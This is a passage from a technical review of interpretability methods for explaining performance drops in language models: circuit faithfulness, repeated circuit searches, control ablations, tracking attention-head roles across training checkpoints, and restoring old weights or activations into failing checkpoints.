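Wang and colleagues saw something similar in practice. They built a simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. By that measure it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But it was a worse description of the model, as they showed with a test of completeness. For any set of heads K in the circuit, the gap

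| F(circuit without K) − F(model without K) |

should be small, because the circuit and the model should respond in the same way to losing the same heads. The simple circuit failed when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes. The 26-head circuit passed those tests, but a search for the worst possible K produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. Even this unusually thorough study had therefore missed something that the model can use.

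Harmful heads can also distort the faithfulness ratio. A circuit that includes half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may match or beat the full model. Faithfulness above 100 percent usually means the circuit leaves out heads with a negative effect.

The score also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that existing methods are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in ablation. They conclude that the scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

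Faithfulness scores are comparable only if they were measured with the same ablation method. Li and Janson used an algorithm to search for circuits on the naming task and compared them with the one that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 percent less error than the hand-found one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less error. The hand-found circuit therefore looks poor under the first three methods but fairly close to the best possible under optimal ablation.

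### Different circuits from the same model

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran repeated circuit searches on unchanged models and got different circuits each time. Finding different components at the working and failing checkpoints is therefore not enough to conclude that the mechanism has changed.

One study used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the same five words again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers made versions of the task with rarer and more common words and ran three searches on each version, with new prompts every time. The search algorithm removes a connection between two components if doing so barely changes the model's output.

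The searches produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common words shared an average of only 38.5 percent of the connections that appeared in either. When the words came from different frequency ranges, the average was 36.6 percent. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, and only a little from changing the words.

The differences between the circuits hardly affected what they could do. When the team added the connections specific to one frequency range to the core shared by all the ranges, accuracy on the other ranges rose 81 to 97 percent as much as it did on that range. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most versions of the task recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Models seem to have several interchangeable routes for the same computation, and small differences in the prompts can determine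 which one the circuit-finding algorithm keeps.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that the same methods distinguished the two rules. Their main result is still limited because they didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, and because copying is an especially simple task.

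A study of a lost head should repeat the search on the working checkpoint several times and keep the heads that appear in most of the runs. A head that appears in only one run is a weak candidate, and its absence from a circuit found at the failing checkpoint is very weak evidence that it was lost.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the way a circuit is evaluated can hide such differences. When testing a circuit, some studies keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those that the search rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A list of heads that passes this looser test may be enough to decide which heads to follow through training, but it can't show which connections those heads act through.

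### Control ablations

Ablating almost any group of heads does some harm. To show that the chosen heads matter especially for the task, the researcher needs to compare them with random sets that have the same number of heads from each layer. The layers should match because heads in early layers can affect every later layer, while heads in late layers affect little besides the output. For the three Name Movers, a control set has two other heads from layer 9 and one other from layer 10, which gives 495 possible sets. Some of these include other members of the circuit, such as head 10.7, so it helps to report the results with and without those sets.

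The chosen set has about a 1 in 101 chance of doing more harm than each of 100 random sets by luck alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a version of this test on connections, and every one of their circuits did better than 100 random sets of equal size. The test was fairly easy to pass because they didn't require the random connections to link up, and a disconnected set may have no way to carry information from the prompt to the answer.

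A second control is to ablate the same heads and test the model on an unrelated task, such as choosing between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. If performance falls there too, the heads may do something general. They could still explain the original drop, since some heads, such as induction heads, are useful for many kinds of text. But if the later checkpoint lost those heads, it should also have got worse at the second task.

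The third control is the average loss on ordinary text. It is too broad to detect a drop on one task, but it can show whether an ablation has damaged the model in general. If the loss rises a lot, the model's failure at the task is poor evidence about what the heads do.

### Heads with negative importance

Ablating a head can also improve performance. In GPT-2 small, the two Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which helps it avoid large losses when it is wrong.

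Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in StarCoder2, a family of code models. They trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether the model's next token would be right, then zeroed the heads that most influenced the classifier. They tested each ablation on 1,000 Java completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. When the task was to predict the end of a line, zeroing a small number of heads in the largest model gave a net gain of up to 271 correct answers, or 13.6 percent of the sample. Zeroing too many made accuracy collapse. In the smallest model, accuracy on the same task collapsed after they had zeroed 200 to 400 of its 720 heads, depending on which group of heads they chose.

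A test set can exaggerate such a gain if half its examples are ones the model originally got wrong. Suppose a model is normally right 80 percent of the time, and an ablation spoils 5 percent of its right answers and corrects 20 percent of its wrong ones. Its normal accuracy would stay at 80 percent, but on a balanced set of 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers it would lose 50 right answers and gain 200. A random control is therefore essential. When Katzy and colleagues zeroed equal numbers of random heads, accuracy gradually fell, so the composition of the test set is unlikely to explain the whole gain. However, 271 is the best result from many ablations of different sizes, so it would probably be lower on new examples.

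Removing some heads whose patterns the classifier associated with right answers improved performance, as did removing some that it associated with wrong ones. A head's activity can therefore correlate with success even though the model does better without it. Only an intervention can establish whether a head helps or hurts, and this matters for explaining a drop. Losing a head with negative importance should, if anything, raise the score, but if such a head became stronger during training, it could lower the score even if no other head was lost.

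## Following a head's role from one checkpoint to the next

Suppose head 5 in layer 8 copied the right name to the output in the working checkpoint. In the failing checkpoint, the head with that number has weights that developed gradually from the earlier ones, but it may now copy the name weakly or do a different job. Another head may have taken over the copying, or several may share it. The head's number only identifies a set of weights, and performance depends on whether any head still copies the name.

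### Tracking a head and tracking a role

One way to follow the change is to measure the same head at every checkpoint. This needs no new search and gives a continuous curve, but a transfer of the role to another head can look like a loss. If the curve falls to zero because, say, head 2 in layer 9 took over the role, the model may be as good at the task as before.

The other way is to fix the role by defining a test for it, such as "attends mostly to the right name and raises its logit", and to apply the test to every head at every checkpoint. This detects when the role moves from one head to another, but a plot of how many heads pass can hide such moves, since the three heads that pass at one checkpoint may not be the three that pass at the next. The count also depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.10, a head whose score falls from 0.11 to 0.09 no longer passes, although it has hardly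 changed. If the model starts to do the task by another mechanism, the role will seem to disappear even though the model can still do the task.

It makes sense to do both, with the same definition of the role throughout, and to plot the raw scores as well as the counts.

### What to plot

The simplest measure is attention to the expected position, such as the average share of attention that the last token gives to the right name, but this doesn't measure what the head writes. The copying test that Wang and colleagues used on the Name Movers calculates what a head would write if it attended perfectly to a name, so a head could keep a perfect copying score after it had stopped attending to names.

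Direct contribution combines the two, since it measures how much the head adds to the logit difference on real prompts. The researcher should calculate it with each checkpoint's own output vectors, because these also change during training. The normalisation before the logits divides by the size of the whole residual stream, so a head's contribution can shrink because other components have started to add more to it.

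The effect of ablating a head depends partly on how well the rest of the model compensates, which can change during training. If the effect rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the head may be contributing more, or the rest of the model may be compensating less.

To compare whole circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

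J(C_A, C_B) = |C_A ∩ C_B| / |C_A ∪ C_B|

Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two circuits each contained a random fraction f of a model's heads, their Jaccard overlap J would be about f / (2 − f), which is 3 percent when f is 5 percent and 33 percent when f is 50 percent. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches of the same model also give different circuits. The overlap between two checkpoints therefore needs two baselines, the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated searches of the same checkpoint.

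These measures can disagree, as in this invented example on the naming task:

| Measure | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Head 8.5: attention to the right name | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| Head 8.5: direct contribution | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 8.5: fall in logit difference when ablated | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Head 9.2: direct contribution | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

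Head 8.5 had already weakened by step 40,000, but performance didn't suffer because head 9.2 had taken over its role. Performance fell only when head 9.2 lost the role as well. The weakening of head 8.5 would not be visible from attention alone. Without the middle checkpoint, someone comparing direct contributions at steps 20,000 and 60,000 would blame head 8.5 for the whole drop, because its contribution and the logit difference both fell by 1.5.

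### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known study to track a head's role alongside a model's ability over training is still the 2022 work on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested for the role by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and checking whether a head attended to the right earlier token and raised that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass the test by relying on familiar phrases.

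They compared this with in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones.) Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap rose to roughly 0.4 nats, so the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. In-context learning never developed much in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads because these need a head in an earlier layer to supply information about the previous token.

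The gap then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes. Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanism may still have changed while the gap stayed flat. Predictions at the 50th token kept improving, and a further reduction of 0.4 nats is probably harder from a lower starting loss, so other mechanisms may have contributed later. They consider their case for induction heads stronger at the time of the change than at the end of training. They also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so it is less surprising that two curves rose together.

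Comparing individual tokens is more demanding. The team measured the loss on each token in the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* book before and after the change. The later model was much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times. Induction heads should produce both the improvement and the error.

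Olsson and colleagues ablated heads more than 50,000 times in total. In small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads, from the start of the change to the end of training. They had no ablations for their largest models. They also used ablations to study how heads contributed to the wider change in the models' predictions. For such a comparison, let t be a token in a fixed sample of text:

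change(t) = loss after(t) − loss before(t)

ablation(t) = loss after, without the head(t) − loss after(t)

If the head produced the change between checkpoints, ablating it should undo the change. The loss on the end of "Dursleys" should rise again and the loss on "Potter" should fall, so the per-token loss changes from ablation should correlate negatively with those between checkpoints.

To test whether a head has been lost, a researcher can ablate it in the working checkpoint and compare the effect on each token's prediction with the change between the working and failing checkpoints. The two should correlate positively, because predictions of the same tokens should get worse in both cases. Comparing token by token is better than comparing averages, since two heads could have the same average effect but matter for quite different tokens. A close match would be evidence that the head was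 lost, but losing an earlier head that feeds it could also worsen predictions of the same tokens.

### Roles that moved in Pythia

Induction heads arrived together with an ability, but what happens to a circuit once it has formed? Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through all 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. They searched for circuits at every checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and also measured the performance of models with up to 12 billion. Besides the naming task, they studied three others:

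| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

Patching every connection at so many checkpoints would have taken too long, so the team used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would change the loss. They then kept the smallest set of high-effect connections that together gave at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

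Once a model had learned one of these tasks, it rarely got worse. Only the smallest model declined markedly, on subject-verb agreement near the end of training. The study therefore mainly provides evidence about heads that change without a drop in performance.

Some heads changed a great deal. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, or roughly step 14,000. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a type that raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was showing more of it. Anyone who tracked only heads 4.6 and 5.9 would have recorded two losses, yet performance on the tasks stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues think that self-repair, in which other components offset a missing one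 within the same run, may have helped, but left the mechanism to later work.

They also tested whether the model still did the naming task in the same way. At each checkpoint they classified the heads again by what they did, then calculated three shares:

1. The share of all heads' direct effect on the logits that came from Name Movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the score of names already in the prompt.
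2. The share of earlier heads' effect on the Name Movers that came from S-Inhibition Heads.
3. The share of earlier heads' effect on the S-Inhibition Heads that came from induction and duplicate-token heads.

The first share stayed above 70 percent, and the other two were generally above 50 percent. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The team tested every checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model after its circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of larger models. They concluded that the algorithm is stable even when different heads take over parts of it.

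This is good evidence that a role can persist even when the heads that perform it change, but all three shares would stay the same if every head's effect halved. The classes are also broad. Any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score could count towards the third share, so considerable turnover among those heads would leave that share unchanged. A researcher who repeats this analysis on a failing checkpoint should plot the size of each effect as well as its share.

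Successor scores also diverged from task performance. The team summed them over all the heads in each circuit, and the total eventually fell while performance on the greater-than task did not. They suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the task, each with a larger effect on the logits. The total may also have fallen because it included only heads in the circuit found at that checkpoint, which would have left out any head that narrowly missed the cutoff.

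Components entered and left the circuits at every checkpoint, although the circuits grew more like the final one as training went on. Larger models had more stable circuits, and the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Similarity to the final circuit rose more smoothly when the team weighted connections by importance, so much of the turnover was probably among components of little importance.

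Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only one family of models and only tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may have more possible solutions, and the algorithm might then change too.

### Continued pretraining and reasoning training

Later studies have followed heads after the main stage of pretraining. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, counted retrieval heads, which find relevant information in long texts. They trained models with 600 million parameters in three designs that differed in the width of the heads, with three runs of each. The models first saw 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then another 8 billion in sequences of 262,144. A head counted as a retrieval head if it scored at least 0.1 on tests that hide a piece of information in a long text. The table gives averages over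 three runs:

| Head width | Retrieval heads before | Retrieval heads after | Heads in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Over the nine runs, 51 of the 52 heads that passed the test before continued pretraining also passed it afterwards. The exception was in a run where one retrieval head stopped passing and another started, so the total stayed at nine and comparing counts alone would have missed the change. Tokui and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Liang and others, in which the top-ranked retrieval heads stayed largely the same late in continued pretraining. This stability is consistent with the Pythia results, since 8 billion tokens is a short stretch compared with the roughly 26 billion over which head 4.6 kept its role.

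More retrieval heads did not always mean better retrieval. In one run with narrow heads, the count rose from three to nine while the model's score on 13 long-text tasks fell from 28.4 to 25.5. Part of the difference may come from the measurement. When testing the models, the team sharpened the earlier models' attention at long distances, because those models hadn't trained on long texts, but not the later models'.

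When the continued pretraining was repeated with every head's query, key, value and output weights frozen, the average number of heads with the role still rose from 4 to 7 in the models with narrow heads. The heads' inputs and some scaling factors applied to queries and keys could still change, and this was enough for several heads to gain the role. Comparing the frozen weights at the two checkpoints would have shown no difference.

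Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced circuits every 100 steps while they trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematical reasoning. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Under SFT, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most persisted to the end. Under RL, heads appeared and disappeared, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Anyone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would miss a head that appeared and disappeared between them.

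Park and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained on the reasoning of a stronger model. About two thirds of the original attention heads stayed active. But they found each version's circuit using prompts built on that version's own style of answer, so some of the difference between circuits may come from the prompts. Ablating new heads by zeroing them lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. The competition has 30 problems, so these are changes of one problem and four problems.

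### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used the overlap between circuits to explain lost abilities. They asked whether RL, which earlier studies found often causes less forgetting than SFT, also preserves more of a model's circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with each method, then searched for a circuit in the original model and in each trained one.

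Their search gives each head a number between 0 and 1, called a mask value. This sets how much of the head's activation comes from a second prompt with a different answer. The search looks for a small set of heads that is enough to make the model give the second answer. The chance figures below are what a random set of the same size would share with the original circuit:

| | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
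|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit, out of 576 | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Original circuit's heads retained | 100% | about 52% | about 68% |
| Expected by chance | | 46% | 51% |

The circuits are so large that much of the overlap would occur by chance, so "52 percent retained" suggests much more continuity than the data support. SFT retained only about 6 percentage points more than chance and RL about 17 points more, which is still a substantial gap between the methods.

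Rojas Nunez and colleagues ran the search separately on each model but don't report how much repeated searches of the original model overlap. If two searches of the unchanged model shared only 75 percent of their heads, for example, RL's 68 percent would be close to full preservation, whereas if they shared 98 percent, both methods would have changed the circuit a great deal.

The paper also reports that, in the training runs that led to high scores on the science questions, SFT retained 63.5 percent of the original heads after one pass through the data and 59.0 percent after two. RL retained 69.8 percent and then 72.5 percent. The second-pass figures differ from those for the final circuits, which were 52 percent for SFT and 68 percent for RL, and the paper doesn't explain why. The two sets of figures may come from different models or different searches, so they shouldn't be joined into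 one curve. RL retained more heads in both, by 13.5 points after the second pass and by about 16 points in the final circuits.

They also suggest that RL may restore parts of the circuit as training continues, because RL's retention rose by 2.7 points, or about eight heads, between the two passes. That rise is smaller than the unexplained 4.5-point mismatch between their two figures for RL.

The researchers also tested whether training had changed the most important heads most. They measured a head's importance by how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they disrupted the head, and compared this with the change in its mask value. The correlation was −0.125 for SFT (p = 0.12) and 0.022 for RL. On this evidence, a head's importance in the original model hardly predicts how its mask value will change, which is another reason not to infer from an ablation in the working checkpoint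 that a head has been lost.

The test has two weaknesses, however. First, it uses the signed change in mask value. If the values rose for half of the most necessary heads and fell for the other half, the correlation could be zero even though these heads had changed more than any others. Using the absolute change would avoid this. Second, the p-value implies that the calculation covered only about 155 heads, since the same correlation over all 297 would have given a p-value of about 0.03. SFT retained about 154 of the original heads. If those were the heads in the calculation, it left out every head that had dropped out of the circuit, but the authors don't specify which heads they used.

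The biggest problem with the explanation is that the circuits and the forgetting were measured on different tasks. The team searched for circuits with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, but tested forgetting on benchmarks for common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and programming. A head that dropped out of the chemistry circuit might never have mattered for programming, and programming might have depended on heads that were never in that circuit. The team reports that RL caused less forgetting but gives no scores for these benchmarks, so readers can't compare the amount of forgetting with the number of heads lost.

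It's also unclear which model the RL run started from. The methods section describes RL as a refinement of the model after SFT, but the retention curves for both methods start at 100 percent of the original circuit. If RL started from the SFT model, the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

A direct test would start with an ability that SFT damaged, such as programming. The researcher would find the heads the original model used for it, repeat the search to see how much the results vary, and track both those heads and their roles through each training run. If RL preserves abilities by preserving circuits, more of these roles should survive RL than SFT, and the runs that lose more roles should also lose more programming ability.

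## Putting the earlier component back into the failing model

Even if a head performed the relevant computation in the working checkpoint and no longer does in the failing one, something else may have caused the drop. The most direct check is a restoration test, in which the researcher puts the old head back into the failing checkpoint and measures the fraction of the lost performance that returns.

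### Patching from one model into another

The method comes from a study of an improvement rather than a loss. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at an apparently unrelated task. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66 percent of the prompts right, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, got 82 percent.

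The team found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. Some heads detect the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and Value Fetcher heads use it to copy the object's name to the output. With only these 72 heads active, the fine-tuned models still had 72 to 73 percent accuracy, compared with about 1 percent for random circuits of the same size. Fine-tuning seemed to have improved the existing mechanism.

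To find out which step had improved, they ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same prompt and copied the outputs of chosen heads from the first into the second. They called this cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching copies activations between two prompts run on the same model. Copying the outputs of the Value Fetchers was enough to raise Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also improved accuracy greatly.

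The better model here is the later one, but the calculation is the same as for a drop. The Value Fetchers have a restored fraction of about 100 percent. Because they are the last step in the circuit, this may reflect an improvement in the heads that find the position rather than a change that fine-tuning made to the Value Fetchers themselves.

### Moving weights or moving activations

A head's output depends on its weights θ and its inputs x, so we can write it as f(θ, x). The failing checkpoint B can receive the old head from the working checkpoint A in two forms:

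| Version of B | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | f(θ_B, x_B) |
| With the old weights | f(θ_A, x_B) |
| With the old activations | f(θ_A, x_A) |

Copying the head's old weights into B makes the head compute a new output from the output of B's earlier layers. Copying its old activations instead gives B the output that the head produced in A, which also depends on A's earlier layers.

It therefore helps to test the old weights and the old activations separately. If the old weights recover most of the lost performance, the change in the head's weights probably matters. If only the old activations do, the head's input is probably damaged, and the search should move to earlier layers. If neither helps, the damage may be elsewhere, or several components may need to be restored together.

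Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, made this comparison for many components. They took a pretrained model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and copied the weights of one component at a time from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one. They measured success by an internal signal associated with following instructions, because a single output token is a poor measure of whether a model obeys an instruction throughout a long answer. The components whose weights restored the signal tended to be in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers mostly collected and passed on what those components had produced. Moving only activations could have led someone to credit the middle heads with a change that training had made earlier in the model.

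Copying weights is also more convenient than copying activations, because the researcher can then test B on anything, like an ordinary model. Copying activations requires running both checkpoints on the same text. If the task calls for a long answer, both models have to read the patched model's output as it is generated, since their own answers would soon diverge.

The advantage of restoring activations is that a researcher can choose the token positions at which to do it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes ablating a set of heads and restoring their outputs on either the prompt or the answer. This separates heads the model needs while reading the question from those it needs while writing the answer. According to the paper, this test alone does not establish what information the heads carry.

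*TULIP* (2026) gives one reason for this. When a patch brings back a forgotten fact, the later layers of the receiving model may already have stored the fact, and the patch may only have triggered its recall. The paper's experiment therefore patches into a model that was never trained on the facts, but a failing checkpoint usually retains most of what the working one learned. A high restored fraction means that the old head, combined with everything B has kept, is enough to recover the performance, so the head need not have stored the ability itself.

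### Running the test

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the component to restore, using evidence from before the test.
2. Put the working checkpoint's version into the failing checkpoint and calculate the restored fraction.
3. Put the failing checkpoint's version into the working checkpoint and calculate the removed fraction.
4. Restore comparable components that are not under suspicion.
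5. Test the restored model on an unrelated task.

Choosing which weights to move takes some care. In some models, a head also has its own biases, which are constants added to the queries, keys and values. Dahiya and Blondin moved these biases along with their Pythia head but left the layer's output bias unchanged, because all the layer's heads share it. In many newer models, a group of heads also shares one set of key and value weights, so restoring them for one head changes the other heads in the group. Sun and colleagues avoided this by moving only the query and output weights. But if training has also changed the shared keys, the old queries may no longer match them. Restoring the whole group avoids that problem, but the result is less specific.

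As in the search for heads, the prompts used to choose a component should not be used again for the final score.

The most useful controls are other heads in the same layers whose weights have changed by about as much. A random head may have hardly changed, so restoring it would do little and the suspected head would pass the comparison too easily. If restoring each of several control heads recovers as much performance as restoring the suspected head, the damage is general to those layers.

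The researcher should also ablate the suspected head in B. Suppose that restoring the head raises the logit difference from 1.0 to 2.5, but replacing its output with an average raises it to 2.2. Then most of the improvement came from removing something harmful that the head now does, and only 0.3 came from bringing back its old function. *Reason to Rote* (2025) makes a related comparison in studying how models memorise wrong labels. It replaces feed-forward activations in a model with those from before the model had memorised the labels, and compares this with inserting activations that the later model had produced on another prompt.

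The reverse swap checks the first result, because the removed fraction may be much smaller if the working model has substitutes for the head. The unrelated task tests whether the restored head improves the model in general. Performance on that task may also fall if the newer head does something useful that the old one didn't.

All these fractions are unreliable when the drop is small. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) proposed moving modules between versions of a model to undo regressions, and tested this with Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 on 50 mathematics questions. In one comparison, the weaker model got three questions right, the stronger model four, and the weaker model with transplanted modules six. They report this as a recovery of 300 percent, but the drop used to calculate that figure was a single question.

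They also tried five different numbers of modules in each comparison and reported the best, without confirming it on a separate set of questions. Answers in this case were limited to only 32 tokens, although the prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step. Both models scored at least 34 percent with 256 tokens, so the short test probably measured how quickly they gave an answer more than how well they could do mathematics. A comparison at 128 tokens is more informative, with scores of 16, 30 and 26 percent and a restored fraction of 71 percent, but it used only 50 questions and has the same selection problem.

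### Compatible internal coordinates

A restored head can only help if the rest of the failing checkpoint can use what it writes. Layers read information from particular directions in the residual stream, but the architecture doesn't determine what each direction represents. In principle, you could rotate all the vectors in the stream and adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave as before. Two models with the same architecture but different random initial weights will therefore usually represent the same information in different directions. Checkpoints from one training run start with the same directions, but these can drift as training continues.

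Suppose the old head writes the right name along one direction, but the later layers of B now read it along a direction 60 degrees away. Those layers will pick up only half of the signal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The restored fraction will then be too low even if the lost head was the only thing wrong. A low restored fraction is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher has checked how closely the two models' coordinates match. If the fraction is high and the controls don't produce the same effect, that is evidence that the coordinates are close enough.

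The same problem can arise inside a head. For any invertible matrix R,

(W_O · R⁻¹) · (R · W_V) = W_O · W_V

so training can change both the value and output weights without changing what the head writes. Restoring just one of them would then combine two incompatible halves. Queries and keys also work as a pair.

Fine-tuning often leaves the way a model encodes information largely intact. Prakash and colleagues found it interesting that activations from their fine-tuned models worked in Llama-7B at all, since the models could have come to encode information quite differently. Compatibility is less surprising for Goat-7B, which was fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. But activations from FLoat-7B, which was fine-tuned without LoRA, also worked.

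Researchers who train the models themselves can make compatibility more likely. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes patching between two models that started from the same base model and were trained on data about the same fictional people, but only one model saw contradictory biographies. Compatibility is less certain between checkpoints far apart in pretraining, when the whole network is still changing quickly.

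Yoon and colleagues checked that the two modules had the same name and shape. This check is necessary, but any two models of the same design would pass it, so it doesn't show whether the models use the same coordinates. Comparing the models' outputs is also a weak check, since they can give the same answer while representing it differently inside.

A better approach is to run both checkpoints on ordinary text unrelated to the task and compare their residual streams directly. At each layer, the researcher subtracts each checkpoint's average vector and calculates the cosine between the two vectors for the same token. Values near 1 mean little drift. If the values are low, the next step is to find the rotation R that minimises

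Σ ‖R · x_A − x_B‖²

on one half of the text, and see how well it fits the other half. If the rotated vectors match much better, the coordinates have turned, and the researcher can apply R to A's activations before inserting them into B.

The researcher can also test directly whether B can use A's coordinates by running the first few layers of A on ordinary text, passing the residual stream to the remaining layers of B, and measuring the loss. If this combined model predicts text about as well as A and B do, drift is unlikely to explain a failed restoration. A good check for a single head is to transplant one that works equally well in both checkpoints. Performance should barely change. If it falls, the transplant itself is harming performance, and the result for the suspected head will also be too low.

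### Reasoning training and long-range recall

*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed restoration experiment on a real drop in performance. It studies hybrid models, which keep ordinary attention in some layers and replace it with linear attention in the rest. Linear attention takes less computation and compresses all the preceding text into a summary of fixed size. The summary loses detail, so these models rely heavily on the ordinary attention layers to recall a particular fact from a long text.

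The team fine-tuned several hybrid models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The models became much better at mathematics but often worse at finding a fact hidden in a long text. The researchers then restored only the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, in the ordinary attention layers of the fine-tuned models.

They used three retrieval tests of increasing difficulty, and all the models stayed close to perfect on the easiest. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers on the second test for three of the four hybrid models, along with the restored fractions, calculated from the paper's scores. Lengths are in thousands of tokens.

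| Model and text length | Before fine-tuning | After | With old queries and keys | Restored fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B, 64K | 94.0 | 81.8 | 91.2 | 77% |
| HypeNet-2B, 128K | 88.0 | 48.4 | 83.2 | 88% |
| HypeNet-2B, 256K | 56.2 | 41.8 | 40.8 | −7% |
| HypeNet-9B, 64K | 95.8 | 64.2 | 100.0 | 113% |
| HypeNet-9B, 128K | 72.4 | 17.4 | 44.0 | 48% |
| HypeNet-9B, 256K | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 | 18% |
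| Jet-Nemotron-2B, 32K | 95.6 | 57.8 | 64.6 | 18% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, 64K | 91.0 | 28.4 | 34.0 | 9% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, 128K | 61.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 3% |

At 128K tokens, restoring the queries and keys of HypeNet-2B recovered 34.8 of the 39.6 points the model had lost, or 88 percent. For HypeNet-9B at 256K, it recovered 10.2 of 57.8 points, or 18 percent. Recovery on this test was poor for Jet-Nemotron and for both HypeNet models at the longest length, although the paper concludes that the method consistently restores long-range recall, with the largest gains where the damage is worst. The changed queries and keys probably explain much of HypeNet-2B's drop at 128K, but leave most of the drop unexplained in several other cases.

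Zhou and colleagues explain the damage by the structure of worked solutions, in which each step depends mainly on the steps just before it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that

g(τ) ≤ C · e^(−τ/W)

where τ is the distance between two tokens, g(τ) is the average size of the training signal acting on the attention between them, and C and W are constants. Training would therefore adjust queries and keys almost entirely for the sake of nearby tokens. But the formula only limits how much distant tokens contribute. It does not prove that adjusting for nearby ones harms long-range attention, and the authors acknowledge that it applies to ordinary pretraining text as well.

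There is also direct evidence that attention changed. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of the 32 heads attended to closer tokens on average after fine-tuning. In the one head examined, restoring the old weights moved some of the attention back to distant tokens. This supports the claim that heads no longer attended as they had before, but HypeNet-5B lost the least of the HypeNet models on the retrieval tests.

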